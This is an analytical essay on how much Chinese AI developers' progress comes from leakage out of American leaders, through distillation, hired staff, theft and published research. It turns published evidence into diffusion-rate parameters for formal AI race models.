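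This limit applies to methods but not to outputs or weights, which already reflect the leader's computing power. DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from Google's BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. A follower that lacks chips may therefore gain more from a large collection of answers from the leader's model than from a full description of how the leader trained it.

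## How much of the followers' progress comes from the leaders

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. As with the invented firms Alder and Birch, a follower could have this lag after doing all its own research or after learning nearly everything from the leader. We could tell which is true only if something changed on the American side.

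A modeller needs to know how fast the followers would advance if the leaders' contribution stopped. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that any estimate of how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current level is a forecast, because it depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

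The effect on followers also depends on how the leader's contribution stops. Suppose Alder, the leader, halts its research but keeps selling access to its models. Birch can keep learning from Alder's best model until the two are level. If Alder instead withdraws access and keeps improving, Birch loses that source at once and the gap may grow. *America First*, a newsletter post from August 2026, raises the possibility that American companies could slow the release of new capabilities without slowing their internal research as much. That might hold back followers that depend on public models while preserving the leaders' advantage.

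### The channels

tilmanr and Schaeffer divide the sources of Chinese capability in two. The homegrown part consists of domestic computing power, talent and data. The part derived from the United States consists of smuggled chips, distillation, purchased reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring), espionage and returning researchers, and the use of American models to speed up work. Their list leaves out published research, which both countries produce and use.

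For a race model, it matters whether a channel would stop helping followers if the leader stopped improving, and whether it transfers any of the leader's knowledge.

| Channel | What the follower gets | If the leader stops improving | Leakage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods | Fewer new results to read | Yes, for the leader's own papers |
| Distillation | Worked answers and skills | Useful until the follower is level | Yes |
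| Leader's models as research tools | Faster coding and experiments | Same help as before, but no better | Partly |
| Hired staff | Unpublished know-how | Less new know-how to bring | Yes |
| Theft | Secrets or weights | Nothing new to steal | Yes, as separate events |
| Purchased practice tasks | Training material | Little change | Mostly no |
| Chips obtained abroad | Computing power | No change | No |

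Chips are the clearest case where "derived from the United States" and "leakage" differ. The American government can try to cut off the supply, so chips belong on a policymaker's list. But Birch doesn't learn anything Alder knows by using chips, and it gains as much from them when the gap is small as when it is large, so they belong in Birch's own research in a model. Even Chinese-brand chips can depend on foreign production. According to Lawfare, factories in Taiwan have historically made most of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, in violation of sanctions.

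Research tools are harder to classify. A Chinese engineer who uses an American model to debug training code works faster without copying anything from that model into her own. This help could become important as models do more of the research, but nobody has measured it.

tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation particular attention because it may have a significant influence and is relatively fixable.

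### The reports of large-scale distillation

In a February 2026 memo to a House of Representatives committee, described in written testimony by Yusuf Mahmood, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling American models. The same month, Anthropic publicly attributed over 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. In June it added 28.8 million exchanges, made over about six weeks by operators it linked to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the American think tank SCSP, collects these figures and gives a total of at least 44.8 million.

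According to the SCSP report, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. In Mansfield's 1985 survey, rivals generally needed about a year to learn how a new product worked. If the MiniMax case is typical, waiting for access to the leader's product accounts for hardly any of the lag in AI.

The number of exchanges is hard to interpret without knowing their length. Nathan Lambert, who has helped to build open American models, assumed in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that each contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. On that assumption, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, and adding Alibaba and DeepSeek would bring the total to between 450 billion and 1.1 trillion. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens to train its Olmo 3 model on worked examples.

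Lambert thought that Moonshot's and MiniMax's data could meaningfully improve their models, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. Many tokens can yield little training data, because developers often use a strong model to sort and rewrite text they already have. In some of its exchanges, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers. Adding another model's outputs can also make the student model worse, so the follower has to do research to use them well.

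The strongest official claim came on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of running distillation campaigns that "form the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, as CyberScoop reported. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens since at least late 2024. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, adds that the agencies valued the extracted capabilities in the billions and claimed that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its $5.6 million training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

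Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse of distillation, but there is little doubt that it happens. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, found Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe it in detail, and considers it essential to the rise of Chinese models. How much it helped is disputed, and an estimate of its dollar value doesn't settle this because it doesn't show how far behind the companies would be without it.

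The timing of the convergence gives the agencies' argument only limited support. According to approximate figures in the SCSP report, the gap on the ECI fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Most of the period when the gap was shrinking came before late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give for the campaigns. Distillation may have started earlier, and the gap might have grown even more in 2025 without it, so the figures don't rule out a large effect. SCSP cautions that benchmark data can't separate Chinese engineering gains from gains due to distillation.

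### What a leader's outputs can replace

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Some Chinese developers are in roughly this position. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

The essay uses the results of training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. This reduced the pretraining compute needed by several orders of magnitude for a mathematics test, but only severalfold for a set of science questions. The table shows how scores fell as the Qwen2.5 models got smaller.

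| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics (MATH) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Judging distillation by the mathematics scores would greatly overrate it. For a broader comparison, Epoch AI uses Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of that project, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in that case. Overall, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, but not tenfold.

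Reinforcement learning limits what the follower can take from the leader. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, explains that distilled answers mainly provide a "cold start" that gets a model to the point where it solves some problems. The rest of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model must learn from its own attempts, so Birch can't use Alder's answers instead. Lambert adds that generating these attempts takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning.

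A cold start, meaning initial fine-tuning on example solutions, is not strictly necessary. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, which worked, though it was less efficient and the model behaved oddly in some ways. The Zyphra essay concludes that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper Chinese developers.

The same essay observes that American developers pay human experts, through companies such as Scale and Surge, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese developers could hire experts at home, but distillation is much cheaper. (Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so its employee knows the practice well but has some interest in defending it.)

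If substitutes exist, the share of training data that comes from the leader overstates the follower's dependence. Suppose Birch takes 60 percent of its data for the later stages of training from Alder's model, and could replace it with experts' work in two months for $20 million. Losing access would set Birch back by only two months, and a race model needs that delay rather than the data share. The agencies could therefore be right that distillation is at the core of these companies' strategy, while Lambert is right that it isn't crucial to their results.

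### The followers' own improvements

Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the main evidence for the view that distillation explains little of the followers' progress. Moonshot said K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 because of changes in architecture, training and data. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert concluded that distillation had made at most a relatively small contribution.

The 2.5-fold gain doesn't prove this, because it includes better data, some of which may have come from American models. The gain also isn't exceptional, since Kimi K2 was a year old and the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had probably fallen three- to sixfold a year across the field up to 2025.

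Kimi K3's engineering is better evidence of Moonshot's own contribution. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes an attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates pieces of text to one another) that needs less computing power for very long inputs, software that makes this design fast enough to train, and reinforcement learning in 51 million small virtual machines. Moonshot published the code for all three. It could not have obtained such a training system by collecting Claude's answers.

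Epoch AI found another sign of independent work in the companies' budgets. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. A company that only followed a known method could skip most of those experiments.

Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company could not simply scale up its computing power and had to focus on fundamental research and efficiency. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov similarly credits Chinese developers with cutting the computing resources that attention needs by an order of magnitude because they were short of chips. But Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers get near the frontier with far less computing power. Either explanation would lead us to expect good models trained on few chips, so the existence of such models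 isn't evidence for one over the other.

### Knowledge that flows to the leaders

Some methods spread in the opposite direction or come from neither country's leading companies. Lambert traces the attention mechanism in Moonshot's Kimi K3 to work that academics did much to advance, including the Gated Delta Networks design from late 2024. By mid-2026, Alibaba's Qwen models, Olmo and the American Nemotron models had used related designs. If American companies had stopped publishing in 2025, Moonshot could still have used the 2024 paper.

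*America First* notes that Chinese developers pioneered several techniques that have become central to American models. American companies also build directly on Chinese weights. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot confirmed that its Kimi K2.5 model was the foundation for Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* points out that an American start-up could legally learn from Kimi when it built its Inkling model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit others from using their models' outputs in this way.

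Cursor and the developer of Inkling are followers too, so these cases don't show that the leaders gained much. The leaders publish little about their methods, so any such gains are hard to see. A model should still allow for them. If Birch gains 0.5 points a month from Alder and Alder gains 0.1 from Birch, leakage narrows the gap by 0.4 points a month.

Followers also learn from one another. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, people familiar with the Chinese industry say that DeepSeek releases a strong base model and other companies close the remaining gap with further training. A company that never used an American model may therefore benefit indirectly from distillation. Some of what looks like American influence may also have come from DeepSeek's own research.

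### Attempts at a number

No one appears to have measured how many months of the followers' progress come from distillation, and Lambert doubted that its contribution would be easy to express as a time gap. After Kimi K3's release, the researcher Gavin Leech shared a rough estimate of how much different factors had contributed. *America First* reports the estimate but notes that Leech's confidence in it was unclear, and describes the whole discussion as speculation.

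In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about six months behind the frontier overall, and cited the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that its pretraining was about eight months behind. Mowshowitz thought later training was closer to the frontier at least partly because of distillation. If distillation accounts for the whole difference, it shortened Moonshot's lag by roughly two months. Moonshot's own work on reinforcement learning probably accounts for some of that difference. But developers also use synthetic text in pretraining, so distillation may have shortened the pretraining lag too.

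Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving in compute leads to a higher figure. Suppose distillation saves a factor of S, and the follower's effective compute otherwise grows by a factor of g each year. The follower would need this long to make up for losing it:

months = 12 × ln(S) ÷ ln(g)

If methods improve three- to sixfold a year and computing per dollar improves by 49 percent, g is between 4.5 and 8.9 for a developer with a constant budget. Losing a threefold saving would delay that developer by six to nine months, and losing a sixfold saving by ten to fourteen. A growing budget would shorten the delay. These figures are probably too high for a developer like Moonshot, because the evidence for the savings comes largely from small models and a few tests, and because the figures leave out any substitute the developer might find for the lost outputs.

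Another approach uses research speed to estimate the contribution of all channels together. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the Chinese developer keeps pace, its own research accounts for roughly 1 ÷ 1.9, or 53 percent, of its progress. The other 47 percent would come from outside, including public research that the leader did not produce. This is far below the 94 percent implied by Gan's model. But the 1.9 is a rough estimate, and a follower may need less research to reach a level that someone else has already shown to be possible, even if it learns nothing further from them.

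Two months seems more plausible to me than a year for distillation alone, but the evidence is too weak to exclude either.

### What a restriction on access could show

A leader that restricted access to its models would create a natural experiment, because this outside change would affect some developers more than others. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April 2026 that companies relying on distillation were building on fragile foundations. Interconnected, a blog whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers, reports that many people expect limited releases of American models to end large-scale distillation. If they are right, and distillation matters a great deal, the companies that used it most should slow down.

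Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers that relied heavily on distillation had been gaining 2.0 ECI points a month and others 1.5. After a restriction, both groups gain 1.4, so the first group has slowed by 0.6 points a month and the second by 0.1. If both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the restriction, it reduced the heavy users' gains by 0.5 points a month, a quarter of their earlier rate.

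Two groups of real developers would be hard to compare. There are few developers, they release models months apart, and some in the second group may build on open-weight models from the first. A follower could also keep using answers it had already collected, so the effect might take a year to appear in its releases. Export controls may also tighten at the same time, as Ahmed warns, and researchers then couldn't tell which restriction caused a growing gap.

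Comparing skills within one model avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable refuses many cybersecurity tasks, so a model trained on its answers should be weaker at cybersecurity than at ordinary coding. Mowshowitz mentions a security researcher who found Kimi K3 did worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his tests, which fits this prediction. But another tester placed K3 near GPT-5.5 on a private cyber benchmark. Even if K3 is weak at cybersecurity, Moonshot may have left cyber tasks out of its training.

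Other models don't fit the prediction well. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) uses the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample to the White House's claim that distilled models fall short of the original. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM-5.1, was four months behind in cybersecurity but six months behind overall. A better test would record how often the leader's model refused each kind of task before the follower trained on its answers, then check whether the follower lagged most on the tasks refused most often.

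## Turning the estimates into leakage parameters for AI race models

Most AI race models have no leakage parameter, which amounts to assuming, usually implicitly, that followers learn nothing from the leader. Adding leakage requires a rule for how the leader's capability affects the follower's progress, and a parameter value for that rule. The value estimated from the same evidence can differ greatly between rules.

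### Race models without leakage

In *Racing to the Precipice*, one of the first formal models of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) gave each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, and the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. A team's capability never changes, so the model has no leakage. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the risk of disaster over a range of values of µ rather than estimating µ from data. They also varied how much the teams know about one another's capabilities, but this knowledge doesn't help a team match a rival.

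Including leakage would have mattered in this model because, when all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety is proportional to its lead over the second team, until the lead is large enough for full safety. Below that point, a leak that halved the lead would also halve the leader's safety.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race over many development steps. A team that ignores safety moves faster than one that doesn't, 1.5 times as fast in their main examples. They assumed this number, explaining that data on the AI race were hard to get. A team's speed depends only on its own attitude to safety. Imitation in the paper means adopting a rival's safety policy because it has a higher payoff, rather than copying the rival's technology.

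*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) extends this model to networks in which some developers have many more connections than others. It lists eleven parameters with the values tried, including speed advantages from 1 to 5, but leakage is not among them.

Newer models often leave out leakage too. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), both firms advance at the same constant speed until they stop for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also lets firms slow down and speed up again, but a firm's capability is still just the sum of its own past progress. If the leader halts, a follower that has kept pace at a steady speed therefore takes exactly as long as its lag to catch up.

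The opposite extreme is full and instant leakage. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, imagines an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All labs then work from one shared frontier and none can get ahead, so they slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. In Gan's calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months at the coordinated pace. Gan notes that real releases come with a lag and that labs keep some research private. A realistic model therefore needs a leakage value between the two extremes.

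### Gan's follower equation

For the race between two countries, Gan gives the follower two sources of progress:

follower's speed = a + δ × G

- a is the speed of the follower's own research.
- δ is the diffusion rate, the fraction of the gap that leakage closes each month.
- G is the gap in capability between the leader and the follower.

When the leader halts, own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, and leakage closes a fixed fraction of whatever is left. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives

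catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

If the follower had been keeping pace before the halt, its lag L is the gap divided by its speed, or G ÷ (a + δG). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves only one unknown, u = δG/a, which compares leakage with own research at the moment of the halt:

catch-up time ÷ L = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

The lag and the catch-up time therefore determine how much of the follower's progress comes from leakage. Gan took both from the AI Futures Project, which judged the lead to be 4 to 8 months and the catch-up time to be about a year, but gave no calculation for either. The table shows what these estimates imply if the catch-up time is exactly 12 months.

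| Lead | Catch-up time ÷ lead | u | Diffusion share | δ per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% | 23.5% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% | 13.3% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% | 7.3% |

The diffusion rate varies threefold across this table, though the catch-up time is the same in every row. The rate is also sensitive to the exact catch-up time behind "about a year". With a six-month lead, a catch-up time of nine months would imply a share of 58 percent, and fifteen months would imply 89 percent.

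In Gan's main version, progress accelerates. Computing power doubles every six months, and research at a given level of computing power becomes ten times as fast over an 18-month period. Fitting this version to a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time gives a δ of 10.6 percent a month and an initial diffusion share of 81 percent. Doubling the period to 36 months raises δ only to 11.2 percent and the share to 82 percent.

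The fitted values imply that the follower's own research is oddly slow, only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. But Parrack estimated that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which would give the follower 29 percent of the leader's.

Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so with 29 percent of the leader's computing power, the follower's own research would run at 53 percent of the leader's speed. The diffusion share would then be only about a quarter, compared with 47 percent in the simpler calculation from the same estimate. Gan's share is lower because the follower only has to match the leader's pace of six months earlier, when the leader had fewer chips. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests that such a follower would catch up in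 about seven months rather than twelve. This suggests that the judgment of a year is too long. The alternative is that Chinese developers get far less out of their chips than American ones do, which is hard to believe given the efficiency of recent Chinese models.

### From a lag to a diffusion rate

The diffusion share, s, is the part of the follower's speed that comes from leakage, or δG ÷ (a + δG). The lag is G ÷ (a + δG). Dividing the share by the lag cancels everything except the diffusion rate:

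δ = s ÷ L

This holds for a follower that is keeping pace at a steady speed. The share can be between 0 and 1, so a measured lag alone shows only that δ is between 0 and 1/L. That range is 0 to 16.7 percent a month for a six-month lag and 0 to 50 percent a month for a two-month lag.

The identity also simplifies the catch-up time to −L × ln(1 − s) ÷ s. The table gives the diffusion rate for several lags and shares, with the catch-up time in brackets.

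| Lag | s = 20% | s = 40% | s = 60% | s = 80% | Upper limit on δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.7% (3.3 months) | 13.3% (3.8) | 20.0% (4.6) | 26.7% (6.0) | 33.3% |
| 4 months | 5.0% (4.5 months) | 10.0% (5.1) | 15.0% (6.1) | 20.0% (8.0) | 25.0% |
| 6 months | 3.3% (6.7 months) | 6.7% (7.7) | 10.0% (9.2) | 13.3% (12.1) | 16.7% |
| 8 months | 2.5% (8.9 months) | 5.0% (10.2) | 7.5% (12.2) | 10.0% (16.1) | 12.5% |

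A diffusion rate of 10 percent appears three times, with catch-up times of 5.1, 9.2 and 16.1 months. A modeller who takes the diffusion rate from another paper but not the follower's own research speed could therefore get the catch-up time wrong by a factor of three.

A modeller who is unsure of the true value of δ also has to change the two parameters together. Halving δ in Gan's main version while holding the follower's own research fixed lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. That is the right calculation for a policy such as better security at American companies. But if δ was only half as large all along, the follower must have been doing more of its own research to be only six months behind. Gan's results for that case give a catch-up time of 7.6 months, down from 12.

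Acceleration complicates the identity. Gan's accelerating version has a lag of six months and a share of 81.5 percent, so s ÷ L would give 13.6 percent instead of 10.6. The leader sped up while it was covering the ground between the two countries, and at the follower's current speed the gap is worth 7.67 months. Dividing 81.5 percent by 7.67 gives the right answer. The general formula is

δ = s × follower's speed ÷ gap

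which requires a scale of capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, a follower that is 8 points behind, gains 1.1 points a month and owes 40 percent of its progress to leakage has a δ of 5.5 percent. If it gains 2.2 points a month with the same gap and the same share, δ is 11 percent. A diffusion rate fitted to 2025 may therefore be too low for late 2026, even if followers depend on the leaders exactly as much as before.

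Because δ is a continuous rate, anyone simulating a race in monthly steps also has to convert it. With no other progress on either side, a δ of 23.5 percent per month shrinks the gap by 20.9 percent over a month, because the rate applies to a gap that narrows during the month. For small values of δ, the difference hardly matters.

### What the older measurements convert to

The economists who measured imitation were not trying to estimate δ, and most of their results fit other kinds of model better. The table pairs each measurement with the kind of model it can be used in.

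| Measurement | Converted value | Main assumption | Model form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation costs 65% as much as innovation | 35% discount on levels the leader has already reached | AI developers save as much as manufacturers did | Cost discount |
| Imitation takes 70% as long | 1.43 times the speed while behind the frontier | The follower starts each project without delay | Cost discount, applied to time |
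| A chip maker learns 0.32 times as much from a foreign rival's chip as from its own | 0.32 units of knowledge per unit of the leader's research | AI research leaks as chip-making experience did | Spillover coefficient |
| Rivals imitated 60% of patented products within four years | 1.9% chance of a match each month | The chance is the same every month | Arrival probability |
| Followers trail by 6 months | 0 to 16.7% of the gap a month | The follower keeps pace at a steady speed | Gap-closing rate |

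A cost-discount model can use Mansfield's average directly. The follower pays 65 percent of the usual price for each level of capability that the leader has already reached, and the full price for anything new.

Converting the discount into a diffusion share requires an assumption about how speed responds to spending. If speed is proportional to spending, a follower that keeps pace on 65 percent of the leader's budget gets 35 percent of its progress from leakage. If speed rises with the square root of spending, as Gan assumes for computing power, the share is 19 percent. With a six-month lag, δ is 5.8 percent in the first case and 3.2 percent in the second. For development costs alone, where the ratio is a more extreme 0.19, the share is 81 percent if speed is proportional to spending and 56 percent if it rises with the square root.

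The time ratio converts in the same way. A follower that needs 70 percent as long for each step moves 1 ÷ 0.70, or 1.43, times as fast as it would without anyone to copy. This assumes that it starts each new project the moment it finishes the last one. A follower that needs this advantage to keep pace owes 30 percent of its progress to the leader, which gives a δ of 5 percent at a six-month lag. (The advantage happens to be close to the factor of 1.5 in the model by Han and colleagues, but theirs is a reward for ignoring safety.)

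Applying both the cost ratio and the time ratio to the same follower would be a mistake, because they largely reflect the same saving. Imitators in Mansfield's sample spent 65 percent as much as innovators over 70 percent as long, so on average their monthly spending was about 93 percent of the innovators'. If speed is proportional to spending, a model that gives the follower a 35 percent discount and also multiplies its speed by 1.43 would make it 2.2 times as fast as a leader that spends the same amount.

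The lag of open-weight models provides a rough check on the time ratio. A follower with the leader's resources and a speed advantage of 1.43 would close a six-month lag in 14 months, even if the leader never slowed down. On public tests, the lag of the best open-weight models has shown no clear trend since mid-2024. Their developers mostly have fewer chips than the leaders, which could cancel the advantage. But the check gives no reason to think that the advantage in AI is much larger than 1.43, unless the shortage of chips hurts followers more than Parrack's estimate suggests.

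A spillover coefficient ties leakage to the amount of research the leader does. If the follower learns 0.32 units from each unit of the leader's research and the two do equal amounts, 24 percent of what the follower learns comes from the leader. If the leader does 3.5 times as much, the share rises to 53 percent. Irwin and Klenow measured this coefficient for experience in producing memory chips, so applying it to AI is a large step, but unlike a fixed share, it accounts for more leakage when the leader does more research.

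Some spillover coefficients do not measure leakage to rivals. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has an optional parameter, the R&D wedge ξ, that reduces the perceived returns to research to represent a market where firms capture only a fraction of the benefits. Estimates of private and social returns could help set ξ. But the model has a single planner who invests for the whole economy, so it has no follower to receive leaked knowledge.

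Arrival-probability models treat catching up as a single event with a random date. If rivals have copied 60 percent of products after 48 months and the chance is the same each month, the monthly chance is 1.9 percent. For AI, an average wait of six months would imply 16.7 percent a month. The upper limit on the diffusion rate δ for the same lag is also 16.7 percent, so the two are easy to confuse. As an arrival probability, the figure means that the follower has a one-in-six chance each month of matching the leader's whole level, with no partial progress before that. If δ is that high and the follower keeps pace at a six-month lag, it does no useful research of its own.

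### How the form of the model changes the answer

Models with different forms of leakage can fit the same history but give different predictions for what happens when the leader stops. This can happen, for example, with a follower that has stayed six months behind the leader and made part of its progress through leakage.

Under a cost discount, the follower keeps the same speed until it catches up, because the discount applies in full to every level the leader has already reached. It catches up in six months whatever the size of the discount. Under a gap-closing rate, leakage shrinks as the gap closes. Under a spillover coefficient, leakage comes from the leader's current research, so it ends on the day of the halt. The follower then relies on its own research alone and takes L ÷ (1 − s) to catch up.

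| Diffusion share | Cost discount | Gap-closing rate | Spillover coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 months | 6.7 months | 7.5 months |
| 40% | 6.0 months | 7.7 months | 10.0 months |
| 80% | 6.0 months | 12.1 months | 30.0 months |

At a low share the choice of form hardly matters. At 80 percent it matters more than any plausible error in the lag.

The choice of parameter also affects what the AI Futures Project's judgments imply. Under a gap-closing rate, leads of 4, 6 and 8 months and a catch-up time of a year imply shares of 94, 80 and 58 percent. Under a spillover coefficient, they imply 67, 50 and 33 percent. No cost discount fits these judgments, because a cost discount would make the catch-up time equal to the lead.

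None of the forms is clearly right. The spillover coefficient ends the follower's gains too early, because the follower can still read a halted leader's papers and may still be able to buy access to its models. The cost discount probably helps the follower for too long, since a student model gains less and less from a teacher as it approaches the teacher's level. The gap-closing rate handles both problems, but the East German data suggest that it overstates what a distant follower gains. This is a smaller worry for Chinese AI developers, who are months behind rather than decades. The gap-closing rate seems the best default for them, though it would be a poor choice for a country that has hardly started.

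A modeller also has to decide which gap leakage acts on. In the second model by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm's internal capabilities become visible to its rival only after a fixed lag, and leakage could be modelled the same way. Birch can't distil a model that Alder hasn't released, so distillation should act on the gap to Alder's public frontier, while theft can act on the gap to its internal one. A rate fitted to one gap will be wrong for the other. If Birch is four months behind Alder's public models and six months behind its internal ones, applying a rate fitted to the public gap to the internal gap would overstate the monthly flow by half, assuming steady progress.

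### Theft as a sudden jump

A modeller can include theft by adding an event that has probability q each month and closes a fraction J of the gap at once. Another method is to add the product of q and J to δ. If q is 2 percent and J is 90 percent (invented numbers), the product is 1.8 percent a month. Under either method, the gap after a year is about a fifth smaller on average if nothing else changes.

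Steady leakage and leakage in jumps leave about the same average lead but imply different risks. With steady leakage, every simulated race ends the year with about four-fifths of the lead intact. With jumps, the leader keeps its whole lead in 78 percent of races and loses almost all of it in the other 22 percent. A leader that needed half of its lead to finish its safety work would therefore succeed in every race with steady leakage but fail in about one in five with jumps.

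The effect of a theft depends on what the thief took. If the thief took only weights and the leader continues at full speed, the gap in Gan's equation returns towards its old size at the rate δ. With a six-month lag and a diffusion share of 40 percent, half of the old gap returns in about ten months. With a share of 80 percent, this takes about five months, because a follower that does so little of its own research falls behind faster. If the leader has halted, the gap does not reopen, so one theft of current weights ends the lead permanently.

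J need not be close to 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could still erase a substantial part of a developer's lead. Going by the earlier comparison of OpenAI and DeepSeek, J might be very roughly 40 percent if a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power steals methods instead of weights. A model can represent an open-weight release as the same kind of event as a theft of weights, but on a date that everyone knows.

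The probability q is the least well-supported number in any such model. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in all of its simulated AI races. Players who had not secured their systems often discovered the theft only near the end. This shows that people who think through a race tend to choose theft, but players risk nothing by trying it, so we can't estimate a real monthly probability from the games.

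q should not stay constant either. The AI Futures Project suggests that if American companies slowed down while rapidly improving their security, their lead at superhuman levels could end up larger than if they had raced. A model with a fixed diffusion rate and no theft can't produce this result, because slowing down always shrinks the gap in such a model. The result can appear if q falls as security improves. The modeller would have to guess how quickly q falls, so it is more honest to run the model with q at zero and then at several positive values than to choose one.

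### Low, central and high values

These values are for the leading Chinese developers following the leading American ones, and they exclude theft. The lag is six months, near the middle of the measured range of two to ten months. Lags of four and eight months are sensible alternatives, and the earlier table lists the corresponding rates.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion share | 20% | 40% | 80% |
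| δ per month | 3.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's speed | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Catch-up time after a halt | 6.7 months | 7.7 months | 12.1 months |

The low share is close to the 19 percent that follows from Mansfield's cost ratio under the square-root assumption. It is also a little below the quarter that Gan's model gives with Parrack's estimate of computing power, and some of that quarter must come from public research that the leader had no part in. Running a model with zero leakage shows how much leakage affects its conclusions, but zero isn't a realistic low value, given the evidence of distillation.

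A central share of 40 percent lies between the two readings of Parrack's estimate, 25 and 47 percent. It is slightly above the 30 to 35 percent that the manufacturing ratios give when speed is proportional to spending. The higher figure allows for distillation, which had no equivalent in manufacturing. The choice of 40 percent is a judgment, and 30 or 50 percent would be about as easy to defend.

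The AI Futures Project's judgments imply the high share for a six-month lead. That share requires the follower's own research to run at a fifth of the leader's speed, which is low for companies that have published major improvements of their own. A four-month lead implies a share of 94 percent, which is too high because the follower's own research would then run at only 6 percent of the leader's speed.

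Sytsma's 15 percent a year comes to a little over 1 percent a month, which is far too slow for frontier AI developers.

If progress accelerates in the model, the same share should correspond to a lower rate. Under Gan's growth assumptions, a share of 41 percent gives a δ of about 5.3 percent rather than 6.8 percent. The catch-up time is almost the same, at 7.6 months.

The values also affect how far the leader can slow down without being overtaken. Gan shows that, at constant speeds, a follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. With the central values, the leader could slow to 60 percent of its current speed and stay ahead indefinitely, although its lead would shrink. The limit is 80 percent with the low values and 20 percent with the high values. If the lag is held at six months, higher leakage gives the leader more room to slow down, because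 less of the follower's progress comes from its own research.

The leading American developers keep overtaking one another, so a model of them needs a diffusion rate in each direction. Lags of one to three months barely constrain these rates, which could be as low as zero or as high as 33 to 100 percent a month, depending on the lag.

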